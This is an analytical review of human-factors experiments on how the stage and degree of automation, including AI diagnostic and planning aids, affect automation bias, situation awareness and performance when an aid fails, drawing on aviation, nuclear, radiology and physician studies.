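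Automation that implemented decisions helped people most, as long as it worked. When automation failed, people recovered less well if the computer had been implementing decisions for them. Automating selection reduced workload and increased situation awareness but improved performance only slightly. The increase in situation awareness is surprising if one expects people to lose track of a situation whenever a machine chooses for them. Perhaps people who did not have to compare options had more attention for the display.

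Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone. Even if two sources produce a better list, someone has to read the second set of options and compare it with the first while the situation changes. A doctor who has thought of two treatments and then reads five more may spend a minute on options that add nothing. The experiment used a fast-moving control task, so it does not show that joint generation would fail where people have an hour to think and the main danger is missing an option. But it does give a reason not to assume that sharing a stage combines the strengths of the person and the computer.

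In the partial-automation condition of *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), the computer found and identified a target, and the pilot controlled the firing of the weapon. The machine therefore handled both situation assessment and interpretation. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The paper recommends that pilots keep the final decision to fire on performance grounds, independent of any moral argument. This control protects against a wrong identification only if the pilot can check the target's identity some other way.

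### Degree of automation

Some experiments found that more automation helped while it worked but made things worse when it failed, some found no such trade-off, and some found that a middle level worked best. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey therefore pooled 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. To compare very different machines, they ranked them by *degree of automation*, which is how much of the work a system does. A system has a higher degree if it covers more stages, works at a later stage, or does more within a stage.

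The definition ranks some machines by degree of automation, but it does not measure the differences between them, and it cannot rank every pair. For example, X-ray software that shows a single diagnosis automates much of an early stage, while software that lists every treatment in the guideline automates a little of a later one. The definition does not determine which has the higher degree. None of the 18 experiments made that kind of comparison, so the meta-analysis cannot help a hospital choose between those two products.

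For each experiment, Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions by degree and again by result, and treated results that did not differ significantly as ties. They then calculated *Kendall's tau*, which measures how well two rankings agree. With ties, the formula is

τ = (C − D) ÷ √[(P − T₁) × (P − T₂)]

P is the number of pairs of conditions. C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in each ranking. Suppose one group of doctors works with no aid, one with a diagnosis and one with a recommended treatment, and only the last group does significantly better than the others. The rankings agree on two of the three pairs, and the third is tied in the results, so τ = 2 ÷ √(3 × 2) = 0.82. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and −1 means exactly opposite orders.

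The measure does not depend on the size of an effect. A one-second improvement counts as much as a one-minute improvement if both are significant. An experiment too small to detect a difference scores 0, as does one where there was no difference to detect.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
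| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

On average, a higher degree of automation went with better performance while the machine worked and worse performance after it broke down. Wickens and his colleagues call this the *lumberjack effect*, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The results are weaker for workload, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and for situation awareness, which narrowly reached it. Of the 11 experiments that measured situation awareness, five found that it fell as the degree of automation rose, four found no relation and two found that it increased.

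In one of the clearest cases, Li, Wickens and colleagues varied which stage was automated while people controlled a simulated robotic arm. Routine performance improved as the degree of automation increased, but workload and situation awareness fell.

A single scale can also hide effects at particular stages. The meta-analysis scored Endsley and Kaber's experiment as showing a strong rise in workload with the degree of automation (tau = 0.80), yet they reported lower workload when the computer selected the option. Both can be true because the conditions varied several functions at once, and automating one could reduce workload while automating another increased it. A designer who knew only the tau would miss the reduction at the selection stage.

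### A boundary between analysis and selection

Onnasch and colleagues then asked whether some increases in degree are worse than others. They picked out the six experiments that compared machines that helped analyse information with machines that helped select an action. These included the experiments by Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and colleagues. The average tau across the six was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Both are further from zero than the averages for all 18, especially the second. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that the harm is most likely when automation crosses from analysing information to choosing what to do.

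Their explanation draws on the *generation effect*, a finding from memory research that people remember things better if they produce them than if they only read them. A doctor who has to choose a treatment works with the facts about the patient, and so knows them better if the software stops working than a doctor who can skip that work by approving a treatment from the screen. Onnasch and colleagues therefore advise designers who are worried about breakdowns to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

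The figure of −0.90 is based on less evidence than it seems to be. Only two of the six experiments have a value for performance after a breakdown, −0.82 and −1, which average to about −0.9. Onnasch and Manzey worked on both. The proposed explanation also has little support. Three of the six experiments measured situation awareness, and only one found that it fell.

The studies by Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and colleagues did not contribute to that figure, because their aids gave wrong outputs rather than breaking down. But they found independently that wrong advice about an action does more harm than wrong information. The case for the boundary therefore combines two findings, one about whether people catch errors and one about whether they can take over when an aid breaks down. Both favour leaving selection to people, but the first is more relevant to software that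 never stops working and is sometimes wrong.

### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning study operators in realistic simulators of nuclear plants, and they doubt that any of this applies there. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students, and they list the results of those four separately.

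| Participants | Routine performance (τ) | Performance after a breakdown (τ) | Situation awareness (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel working outside their specialty | −0.82 | No value | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel on an imagined future task | 0 | No value | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots (Sarter and Schroeder) | 1 | No value | No value |

Jamieson and Skraaning see little support here for a trade-off in complex work. The table shows that more automation did not reliably help professionals even when it worked. It shows much less about failures, because only the controllers had to cope with a breakdown. It also omits Sarter and Schroeder's most relevant result, that wrong commands harmed pilots' performance more than wrong status information did. The table is based on a meta-analysis that coded only how well the displays worked when they were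 accurate. Their experiment was the only one of the four to test professionals in their own job in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole cockpit.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in which licensed operating crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear plant. A computerised system helped the crews test the equipment that relieves excess pressure. Crews worked manually and at three higher degrees of automation. Situation awareness increased with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear. In an earlier summary, apparently of the same data, Jamieson and Skraaning described the improvement in awareness as large.

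They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying findings from simple tasks to complex work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most serious is that the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid fails, and in this scenario the aid kept working. The failure was in the plant, where a valve would not close. Working software might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, and more automation might help more. The hospital equivalent would be testing whether doctors rely too much on the X-ray software by giving them a patient who suddenly gets worse while the software continues to give correct readings.

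They also question the measure of situation awareness. Operators judged which plant measurements were important, which someone with good general knowledge could do without following events. An operator could know that a valve's position matters without knowing that the valve is open. The usual alternative is to pause the simulation, blank the screens and ask for current values, but this interrupts the crew's work. The answers may still reveal something about the crews' understanding, but they are weak evidence that the crews were following the plant more closely.

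The remaining objections concern what the experiment could detect. Each condition had eight crews, which might be too few to find a real difference. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether a benefit in normal running came with worse performance during failures. Finally, as the degree of automation increased, operators reported more problems with being "out of the loop", meaning that they lost track of what the automation was doing. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance did not decline, while Wickens and colleagues gave them more because the questions were about the effect in dispute.

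Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) that their sceptical conclusions stood. They did not accept that a null result is uninformative, since they suspect that the effects outside the laboratory are too small to matter. That argument works only if the experiment can rule out an effect large enough to matter, and a non-significant difference between a few crews does not do that by itself. The operators' ratings cannot settle the question either, because experienced crews may have known that the automation would leave them struggling in a worse emergency, or may simply have disliked it.

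### What divides the two sides

Task realism and expertise are hard to separate in this dispute because the experiments with professionals are mostly the ones with realistic tasks. Experts may manage automation better than students because they already know the plant, or because a realistic control room gives them other ways to check, such as alarms, colleagues and a second instrument. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to test experts on simple tasks or train novices for much longer on realistic ones.

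The two sides also disagree about what counts as a failure, and this seems to explain more of the conflict between their results than expertise does. Wickens and colleagues want a test in which the aid breaks down or gives wrong advice. Skraaning and Jamieson argued in 2024 that this is too narrow, because automation in real plants and aircraft often goes wrong while working as designed. In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, for example, a sensor gave wrong data to a system that then responded as programmed. Their argument is a good reason to study more kinds of failure, but their nuclear experiment still doesn't test the lumberjack effect, because the aid neither broke down nor received wrong data.

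The nuclear experiment also does not clearly test the boundary between analysis and selection. Its crews followed procedures, which already specify much of what to do next. If crews have little to select even when working manually, automating more of the procedure may remove little selection. The results could then be correct for nuclear procedures but irrelevant to a doctor choosing between antibiotics, a drug that clears fluid and hospital admission.

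Jamieson and Skraaning have a deeper objection to how researchers score the degree of automation. They cite a report for the FAA on airlines that told pilots to use automation according to a simple hierarchy of levels. The airlines later abandoned the hierarchy because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions on and off independently, and the resulting combinations don't fit a single order. Jamieson also describes asking a software architect at an oil drilling workshop whether his technical group had found levels of automation useful. The architect said the idea was too abstract for designing drilling systems.

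*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report from the US National Academies, defends the levels. It endorses replies by Kaber and Endsley that levels describe how people and machines can share control, that they can change during a task, and that every designer has to make these choices anyway. Designers do have to make them, but they can do so function by function, as the pilots do, without combining the choices into one overall degree of automation. The objection from the airlines therefore weakens the case for a single scale more than the case for stages. Thomas Sheridan, who helped to invent the levels, doubts that there can be a science of dividing work between people and machines. In a commentary quoted by EE World, a trade publication, he expects the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience and trial and error.

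On balance, the finding that wrong advice about an action does more harm than wrong information has better support than the general rule that a higher degree of automation makes failures worse. The narrower finding comes from three different tasks, and the participants included professional pilots. The evidence for the general rule comes mainly from students and is weak for situation awareness, and the rule has not been tested well with professionals. A good test would need enough experienced crews, an aid that is itself wrong or breaks down, and a measure of performance in normal operation.

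### From fixed rules to learning machines

Most machines in these experiments followed fixed rules and displayed what their designers had chosen in advance. *Human-AI Teaming* nevertheless applies the findings to AI. The National Academies judge that AI will be most useful, and least likely to leave people out of the loop, if it helps them understand events, especially by combining large and varied data sets. AI that advises on decisions may help if people can easily understand why it gives that advice, but it may also bias them. AI that performs a whole function, from gathering data to acting, carries the most risk. The report found that intermediate levels of automation improve situation awareness compared with full automation, but generally not enough to overcome the out-of-the-loop problem.

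This advice is reasonable for rule-based systems, but some of it may not apply to AI. A navigation display that fails usually stops or shows something odd, whereas a classifier that misclassifies an X-ray still displays a diagnosis in the usual place and format. Experiments with wrong outputs are therefore a better guide to such software than experiments with breakdowns. AI that combines data also interprets it. If it summarises a patient's record wrongly, the doctor gets a false picture, as pilots did from inaccurate status displays. Those pilots did worse than pilots without an aid.

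Laboratory experiments may overstate or understate the harm from automation failures because of when the failures occur. Experimenters usually make the machine fail at random, so participants can learn how often it fails but not when. In a hospital, doctors might learn that the software makes more mistakes on blurred images and check those more carefully, which would make its mistakes less harmful than an experiment suggests. But most experiments also include several failures in one session, and people often miss the first failure and are better at detecting later ones. A doctor using very reliable software may go months between failures and be as likely to miss each one as if it were the first, so the software's mistakes could also be more harmful than an experiment suggests.

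Researchers still run new experiments on rule-based automation. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) examines how levels of automation affect workload and trust in simulated nuclear plant operation. Benk and Miller's word puzzles come closer to testing stages with AI, because one group could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation. But that group's help differed in form as well as stage from the help given to the groups with recommendations, since exploring takes effort and reading a recommendation does not.

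An experimenter repeating Sarter and Schroeder's design with a language model would have to restrict what the model displays. One group of doctors could see only a summary of the patient's record, another only a diagnosis and a third only a treatment. All three outputs would have to contain the same underlying error, such as mistaking fluid in the lungs for an infection. Otherwise, the groups might differ only because one error was easier to spot than another.

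## Experiments that trace where a recommendation takes hold

Even if every group of doctors received the same underlying error, their prescriptions would show only which output did the most harm, not what each doctor did with it. *Process tracing* means recording what people look at, ask for, say or conclude as they reach a decision, as well as the decision itself.

Suppose the software wrongly reports pneumonia and recommends antibiotics, and the doctor prescribes them to a patient whose ankles are swollen with fluid. The doctor could have made this commission error in four ways.

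| What the doctor did | Stage that failed | Looked at the ankles? | What the doctor would report about them | Diagnosis before prescribing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never looked | Situation assessment | No | Nothing | Pneumonia |
| Looked without taking in the swelling | Situation assessment | Yes | They were normal | Pneumonia |
| Noticed the swelling and discounted it | Interpretation | Yes | Swollen from standing | Pneumonia |
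| Diagnosed heart failure and deferred to the software | Selection | Yes | Swollen with fluid | Heart failure |

The doctor's own report about the ankles would distinguish all four cases if it were accurate, but people may forget what they saw or explain it differently afterwards. Other measurements depend less on memory but distinguish fewer cases. A recording of the doctor's gaze identifies only the doctor who never looked, and a diagnosis written down before the prescription identifies only the one who deferred.

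### Where people look

Radiology had a scheme of this kind long before modern AI. In 1978 Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody recorded people's eye movements as they searched chest X-rays for nodules, small round spots that can be cancers. They called a missed nodule a *search* error if the person's gaze never came near it, a *recognition* error if the gaze passed over it briefly, and a *decision* error if the gaze stayed on it for a long time. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors, so in most cases the person had looked at the nodule without reporting it.

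Search and recognition errors both belong to situation assessment as defined here. Most decision errors are failures of interpretation, since the person has seen the spot and judged it harmless. However, only a cut-off for gaze time separates recognition errors from decision errors, and a long gaze does not prove that someone was weighing the evidence.

Software that marks suspicious places in an image could prevent search errors at the marks but cause them elsewhere. Trafton Drew and colleagues tested this in 2012 with 47 people without medical training, who searched for a target in visual noise. A simulated aid marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. When the marks showed where a target might be, people detected more targets overall but missed unmarked ones more often than people without the aid. In a second experiment, the marks gave information about what an object was,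 and detection did not clearly change. In both experiments, people with the aid examined less of the image.

That experiment used a laboratory imitation of older detection software. In 2025 Jessie Gommers and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms with and without a current AI system. With the AI, the radiologists were more accurate, looked longer at the areas that contained lesions and looked at less of the rest of the breast. Looking less elsewhere saves effort when the AI's marks are right, but it could also lead a radiologist to miss a cancer that the AI left unmarked.

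Automated aids do seem to cause omission errors of this kind. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared people's responses to the same events with and without an aid, and concluded that at least the omission errors arose because people had one. When the aid did not fail, it still raised accuracy from 83.68% to 88.67%.

Alberdi (2009) warns designers against assuming that the main risk is complacency, meaning that people hand their responsibility over to the machine. Complacency is the usual explanation when people miss a target that the software left unmarked, but there are others. If software marks nearly every cancer, the absence of a mark is real evidence that a spot is harmless, and a radiologist who gives it some weight is not being lazy. The error is then one of interpretation, and telling the radiologist to look harder would not prevent it.

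### Checking the readings and following the advice anyway

Gaze is hard to interpret partly because looking takes so little effort. In a series of experiments in Berlin, people had to take a deliberate step to see the evidence. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) asked participants to supervise a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants could check a diagnosis by calling up the relevant readings, so the researchers could record what each person checked. After a run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

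Some participants followed the aid's recommendation without calling up all the readings they needed. Others called up the readings that contradicted the recommendation and followed it anyway. Manzey and colleagues concluded that some people actively discount contradictory information, while others look at it without taking it in. They therefore found evidence for three of the four rows in the table, using one task and one kind of aid.

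They also compared aids with different degrees of automation. Each gave a diagnosis, and the more automated ones also recommended or carried out the repair. Commission errors occurred at every degree of automation. This complicates the finding that wrong advice about an action does more harm than wrong information, because here a wrong diagnosis was enough to cause commission errors.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports a related experiment with 24 participants. In training, some worked through cases in which the aid failed to raise an alarm, while the rest were only told that it might fail. Those who experienced missed alarms were less complacent about alarms and made fewer omission errors, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully and followed wrong ones just as often. They seem to have learned to distrust only the aid's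 alarm function. If doctors learn in the same way, one who has seen X-ray software overlook a fracture may search later images more carefully but still accept "pneumonia is likely" without question.

How much people check also depends on what else they have to do. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency occurs when a manual task competes with the automated one for attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not remove it. A doctor with one patient and plenty of time may therefore check more than these experiments suggest.

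### Flight planners and backward influence

In the life-support experiments, the aid's diagnosis affected how people handled evidence about that diagnosis. Backward influence is the stronger claim that a recommendation about what to *do* changes what people look for and how they understand it. The flight-planning experiments come closest to testing this directly.

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied 30 airline pilots who had to reroute flights around bad weather. The researchers were interested in *brittleness*, the tendency of software to fail in situations its designers did not anticipate. Pilots with the simplest version of the planning software sketched routes on a map, and the computer worked out consequences such as fuel use. A second version also found a route on request, within limits the pilot set.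 The most automated version proposed a route at the start, before the pilot had explored the problem.

In most situations the proposals were reasonable, but in some the computer's model left out something important about the weather and its route was poor. Pilots who were automatically given a poor route were more likely to choose it than pilots who only sketched. The researchers asked pilots to think aloud to compare how they explored the problem as well as which route they chose. The team repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* examines when computer-generated plans influence dispatchers and how the plans change their thinking. In a 1997 paper on brittleness, Smith, McCoy and Layton argued that an early suggestion can both narrow how a person reads the data and bias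 how they compare alternatives.

If they are right, the recommendation affected interpretation, and this is the best evidence for backward influence in a realistic planning task. The results also fit a more modest explanation, that the recommendation ended the pilots' search early. In Klein's model, experienced people look for an action that works and stop when they find one. A pilot who receives a route that seems to work may therefore never examine the weather along the alternatives. That pilot would understand the situation less well even if the proposal had not distorted how they read any piece of evidence. Thinking aloud does not settle this, since people who have less planning to do also have less to say. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need pilots with and without the proposal to judge the same weather data.

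### Asking for an answer first

Researchers can also trace the influence of advice by recording what people think before they see it. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists identify findings in animals' X-rays with an AI tool. Some saw the AI's output from the start, while others gave a provisional answer first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Answering first did not make them slower.

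Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. This looks more like commitment to an answer already given than the result of a better search, which should have helped them reject wrong advice without making them reject right advice too. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people weigh two opinions than about how they examine an X-ray.

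Experiments since *Who Goes First?* have recorded first answers in more detail. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. The estimate matters because a genetic test of the tissue can miss a mutation if too few of the cells come from the tumour. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then judged them again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half the images had a ten-second time limit.

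The design allowed Rosbach and colleagues to measure automation bias and anchoring separately. They counted automation bias when an expert's first estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test, and the second followed the AI to the wrong side. Anchoring is a matter of degree, and a common measure is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

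Suppose the true figure is 30%, the expert first says 35% and the AI says 10%. If the expert then says 26%, the weight given to the AI's advice is (26 − 35) ÷ (10 − 35) = 0.36, and the answer is still on the correct side of the cutoff. If the expert instead says 20%, the weight is 0.6, and the expert has also shown automation bias because the AI's advice moved the answer to the wrong side.

Of the 560 estimates made with the AI, 67 crossed the 25% line to the AI's side. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38, so the automation bias rate was about 7% (38 of 560). The rate was the same with and without time pressure, but these errors missed the true figure by an average of 27.8 percentage points under pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. To measure anchoring, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted the final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's.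 The expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Under time pressure, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. On average, estimates were closer to the truth with the AI than without it.

A weight of 0.44 is not in itself a bias, because giving independent advice about half the weight is generally rational, as Rosbach and colleagues note. The comparison also lacks a control group that made the second set of estimates without the AI. Two estimates by the same person two weeks apart will differ anyway, and some will cross the 25% line in the AI's direction by chance. The regression has the same weakness. If the first estimate, the second estimate and the AI's estimate each equalled the true figure plus a random error of the same typical size, the regression would give the first estimate and the AI's estimate equal weights even if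 the expert had never looked at the AI's, because both help to predict the truth. The AI probably did influence these experts, but measuring how much would require a group who judged the images twice unaided.

The experiment also does not show at which stage or stages the AI influenced the experts. The screen displayed both the cells the AI had detected and its final percentage, so experts could have used the AI to find cells, classify them or decide on a percentage.

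### Cadets and civilians

An experiment with much less delay between the two answers avoids the problem of memory and drift. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomised whether the advice was right.

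In the easier rounds, where people could verify the answer from the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and members of the public did so in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people are much more likely to ignore good advice than to accept bad advice.

The second result is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues describe the trials behind it as ones in which the AI contradicted the first answer, and they count 1,592 for the public. But four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI, so 702 people doing five easier rounds each should have produced about 1,560 trials with *any* AI advice (702 × 5 × 4/9). The same calculation gives 524 for the cadets, and the paper reports 516. The totals therefore seem to include trials in which the AI agreed. If so, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept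 the same answer would count as rejecting correct advice, which would greatly inflate the figure.

This problem affects the first result less, because someone who abandons a right answer for a wrong one has followed bad advice. It would only make the percentages too low. In an analysis restricted to wrong advice, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Some people who switched from a right answer to a wrong one may have only guessed right at first. In practice rounds, members of the public were right only 52% of the time on a question with two possible answers, so many were close to guessing, while the cadets were right 77% of the time. Someone who has guessed has little reason to keep their answer when advised otherwise, so a switch is not clear evidence that they deferred despite knowing better. The cadets still switched less after the analysis adjusted for practice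 scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of what a person knew about a particular aircraft.

Little of this was specific to machines, either. Members of the public changed their answers in 12.1% of trials with AI advice and 11.1% with human advice, and the cadets in 6.5% and 6.1%. Cadets responded more to whether the adviser had been extensively tested, switching in 8.5% of trials when it had and 4.6% when it had not. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots were in wide use, so the difference between the groups may be partly due to the date as well as to military training.

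### Judging the advice before acting on it

Recording an intermediate conclusion can also change the decision that follows. Humr and Canan (2024), in *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, tested this with 192 online workers and military graduate students. Participants acted as image analysts and saw 21 pictures in which a simulated AI had labelled and counted objects with 48% accuracy. One group had to agree or disagree with each output, while the other only acknowledged it. Both groups then rated how likely they were to leave such decisions to the AI in future, and the researchers treated a rating of 75 or more out of 100 as a decision to delegate.

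If stating a judgement only reveals what a person already thinks, the group that stated one should delegate as often as the group that did not. Their expected rate is

share who agree × share of those who delegate + share who disagree × share of those who delegate

With five seconds for the delegation rating, the delegation rate among people who first made a judgement was 0.71 × 0.60 + 0.29 × 0.14 = 0.46, compared with 0.41 among people who made none. Humr and Canan found that the rate was higher after a judgement at six of the seven time limits. They propose a model based on quantum probability, in which answering a question creates a definite state of mind that did not exist before.

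The differences are small, averaging 2.6 percentage points and reaching about five at most. If people did three of the 21 tasks at each time limit, each rate comes from fewer than 300 ratings, so a five-point gap between two different groups could easily be chance. The pattern across time limits is weaker evidence than it appears, since the same people contributed to all of them. If the effect is real, one ordinary explanation is that someone who has just endorsed an answer may want to be consistent.

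Under either explanation, asking doctors whether they agree with the software's diagnosis may make them slightly more willing to rely on it, even if the hospital only wants to find out what they think. Greater reliance would have been a poor outcome in this experiment because the AI was wrong more often than it was right.

### Wrong advice from a language model

For language models, the most relevant evidence is a randomised trial with physicians. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all trained to use AI, diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ordinary medical sources, and did not have to use the AI. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations,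 and for the other half the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Graders scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians who received error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. So training in AI and the freedom to ignore its advice did not protect these physicians from its errors.

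It is less clear how much the wrong advice harmed the physicians, because the trial compared it with correct advice and had no group diagnosing the same cases without AI. A physician who would have missed a diagnosis unaided might reach it with correct advice and miss it with wrong advice. That physician would score lower with wrong advice even though the advice only failed to help.

The trial also provides little evidence about the stage at which the error occurred. The physicians read prepared descriptions that already contained the relevant facts, so they could not miss a finding by failing to examine the patient. The error therefore most likely occurred during interpretation, although a physician could still have skimmed the case after reading a confident diagnosis. The graders looked at findings for and against each diagnosis as well as the conclusion. Unlike a single total, separate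 scores for these parts could show whether misled physicians left out the contradictory findings or listed them and explained them away.

Researchers have since studied newer models and other users. In a 2026 trial, Sheikh, Alizai and their colleagues gave 72 physicians six cases with ChatGPT-5.1 to test a nudge against automation bias. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students used a chatbot built into a web application. The effect measured in 2025 involved GPT-4o, which is well behind current models, and errors that the researchers had planted, so its size is a poor guide to the effect today. Physicians may also have less reason to check a model that errs less often.

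### Not looking, discounting or deferring

The best-supported explanation for a commission error depends on the task. Failure to look at the evidence has the strongest support when the evidence is spread over a large display or takes effort to obtain, as in visual search or supervising a plant. In those tasks, researchers directly observed that people did not look. This explains much less when the evidence fits on one small picture or page, as it did for the cadets and the physicians.

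Discounting best explains why people who called up the contradictory readings on the life-support system still followed the aid, though some may have looked at the readings without taking them in. It is also the most natural explanation for the physicians' errors, but that is an inference from the format of the task, because nobody recorded what the physicians made of the contradictory findings.

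Deference is hardest to demonstrate in someone who has judged correctly. Pathologists, cadets and civilians all abandoned correct answers, so advice doesn't mislead only people who have no answer of their own. But a person who switches may have been persuaded, which means their interpretation changed and they did not defer. To show deference, researchers would have to ask people what they believe after they switch. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics but still thinks heart failure is more likely has deferred, while one who now thinks pneumonia is more likely has been persuaded. None of the experiments described here reports asking this question.

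Models of response times provide indirect evidence that deference depends on how reliable the aid is. In the air traffic experiment in *Automated decision aids*, people treated the 75% reliable aid mainly as an adviser, while the 95% reliable aid's advice influenced their answers more directly.

Experiments that record a first answer before giving advice cannot show how the advice might influence the earlier stages, because the person has already searched and interpreted by the time it arrives. The results could suggest that advice affects only the final choice when the design prevented any earlier effect. Eye-tracking avoids this problem, but it records where the eyes point, and radiologists can notice a shape at the edge of vision or stare at a nodule without registering it.

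The evidence for backward influence therefore comes from the few experiments that showed people the advice while they were still exploring. Drew's participants searched less of the image even when the aid told them what an object was but not where to look, so an interpretation affected situation assessment. The flight planners explored less when they began with a proposed route. In both cases the advice reduced how much people looked at, but there is weaker evidence that it distorted how they understood what they saw.

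## Experiments that move AI help to an earlier stage

If an early recommendation cuts a person's search short, software might help more by supporting the search and giving its recommendation later or not at all. The X-ray software could gather the patient's record onto one screen, or list the evidence for and against heart failure, without naming a drug.

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) describes two medical systems designed along these lines. Lindvall and colleagues built a tool that takes pathologists to the regions of an image that may contain a tumour, without showing how it classified them. They tuned it to miss as few tumours as possible, so a pathologist who finds nothing in those regions can be fairly sure that the rest of the image is clear. The other system is a redesigned tool for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The old version gave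 a risk score, and the new one suggests laboratory tests that would reduce the doctor's uncertainty. Both tools still require trust. For example, a pathologist who checks only the suggested regions is relying on the tool not to have missed a tumour elsewhere.

### Helping pilots before the emergency

Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, argues that help should come earlier because reasoning backwards from a finished recommendation adds a task to the decision and starts from an answer that may be wrong. Zhang wants software to help people during *forward reasoning*, as they work from the facts towards a choice.

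He studied diversions, in which pilots have to choose another airport because the flight cannot reach its destination. Eight pilots who discussed two mock-ups of a planning tool told his team that they prepare for diversions throughout a normal flight by keeping track of the situation and always having a plan B. A tool that appears only in an emergency does not support that preparation. The pilots also said that they would not trust software blindly, but did not want to have to question every recommendation.

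In the main experiment, Zhang and his colleagues gave each of 32 professional pilots one of four versions of the tool to use in a flight simulator. Each pilot faced an engine failure, a passenger's heart attack and the closure of the destination airport, Hamburg. For the closure, the software rated Hanover the best alternative. It did not account for the many other Hamburg-bound flights that would also divert there, which had filled Hanover up in a real incident.

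| Version | Before the emergency | During the emergency | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | A table of nearby airports | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | Nothing | The table with up to three recommended airports and coloured warnings | 6 of 8 |
| Hints | The table with coloured warnings | The same, adjusted to the emergency | 4 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | The table with coloured warnings | Recommended airports and coloured warnings | 3 of 8 |

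Only the pilots who had recommendations without earlier hints differed significantly from those without AI. This is limited support for hints, because the important comparison is between hints and recommendations. The same statistical test gives a p-value of 0.30 for six pilots against four, and 0.16 for six against three, so chance could easily explain either difference.

The hints also introduced a bias. Berlin was a good alternative, but its runway was slightly wet, and the software coloured this red. Pilots who saw the plain table mentioned the runway briefly or not at all. Many of those who saw the red found it hard to ignore, even though they judged the runway safe, and one said it was why they had looked at Hanover. Software can therefore influence a choice without recommending anything, by colouring some facts and not others.

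In the Hamburg scenario, the plain table did best. It also helped with situation assessment, because it brought together facts that pilots normally have to collect from several sources. Thirty of the 32 pilots said the quick overview was the tool's greatest benefit.

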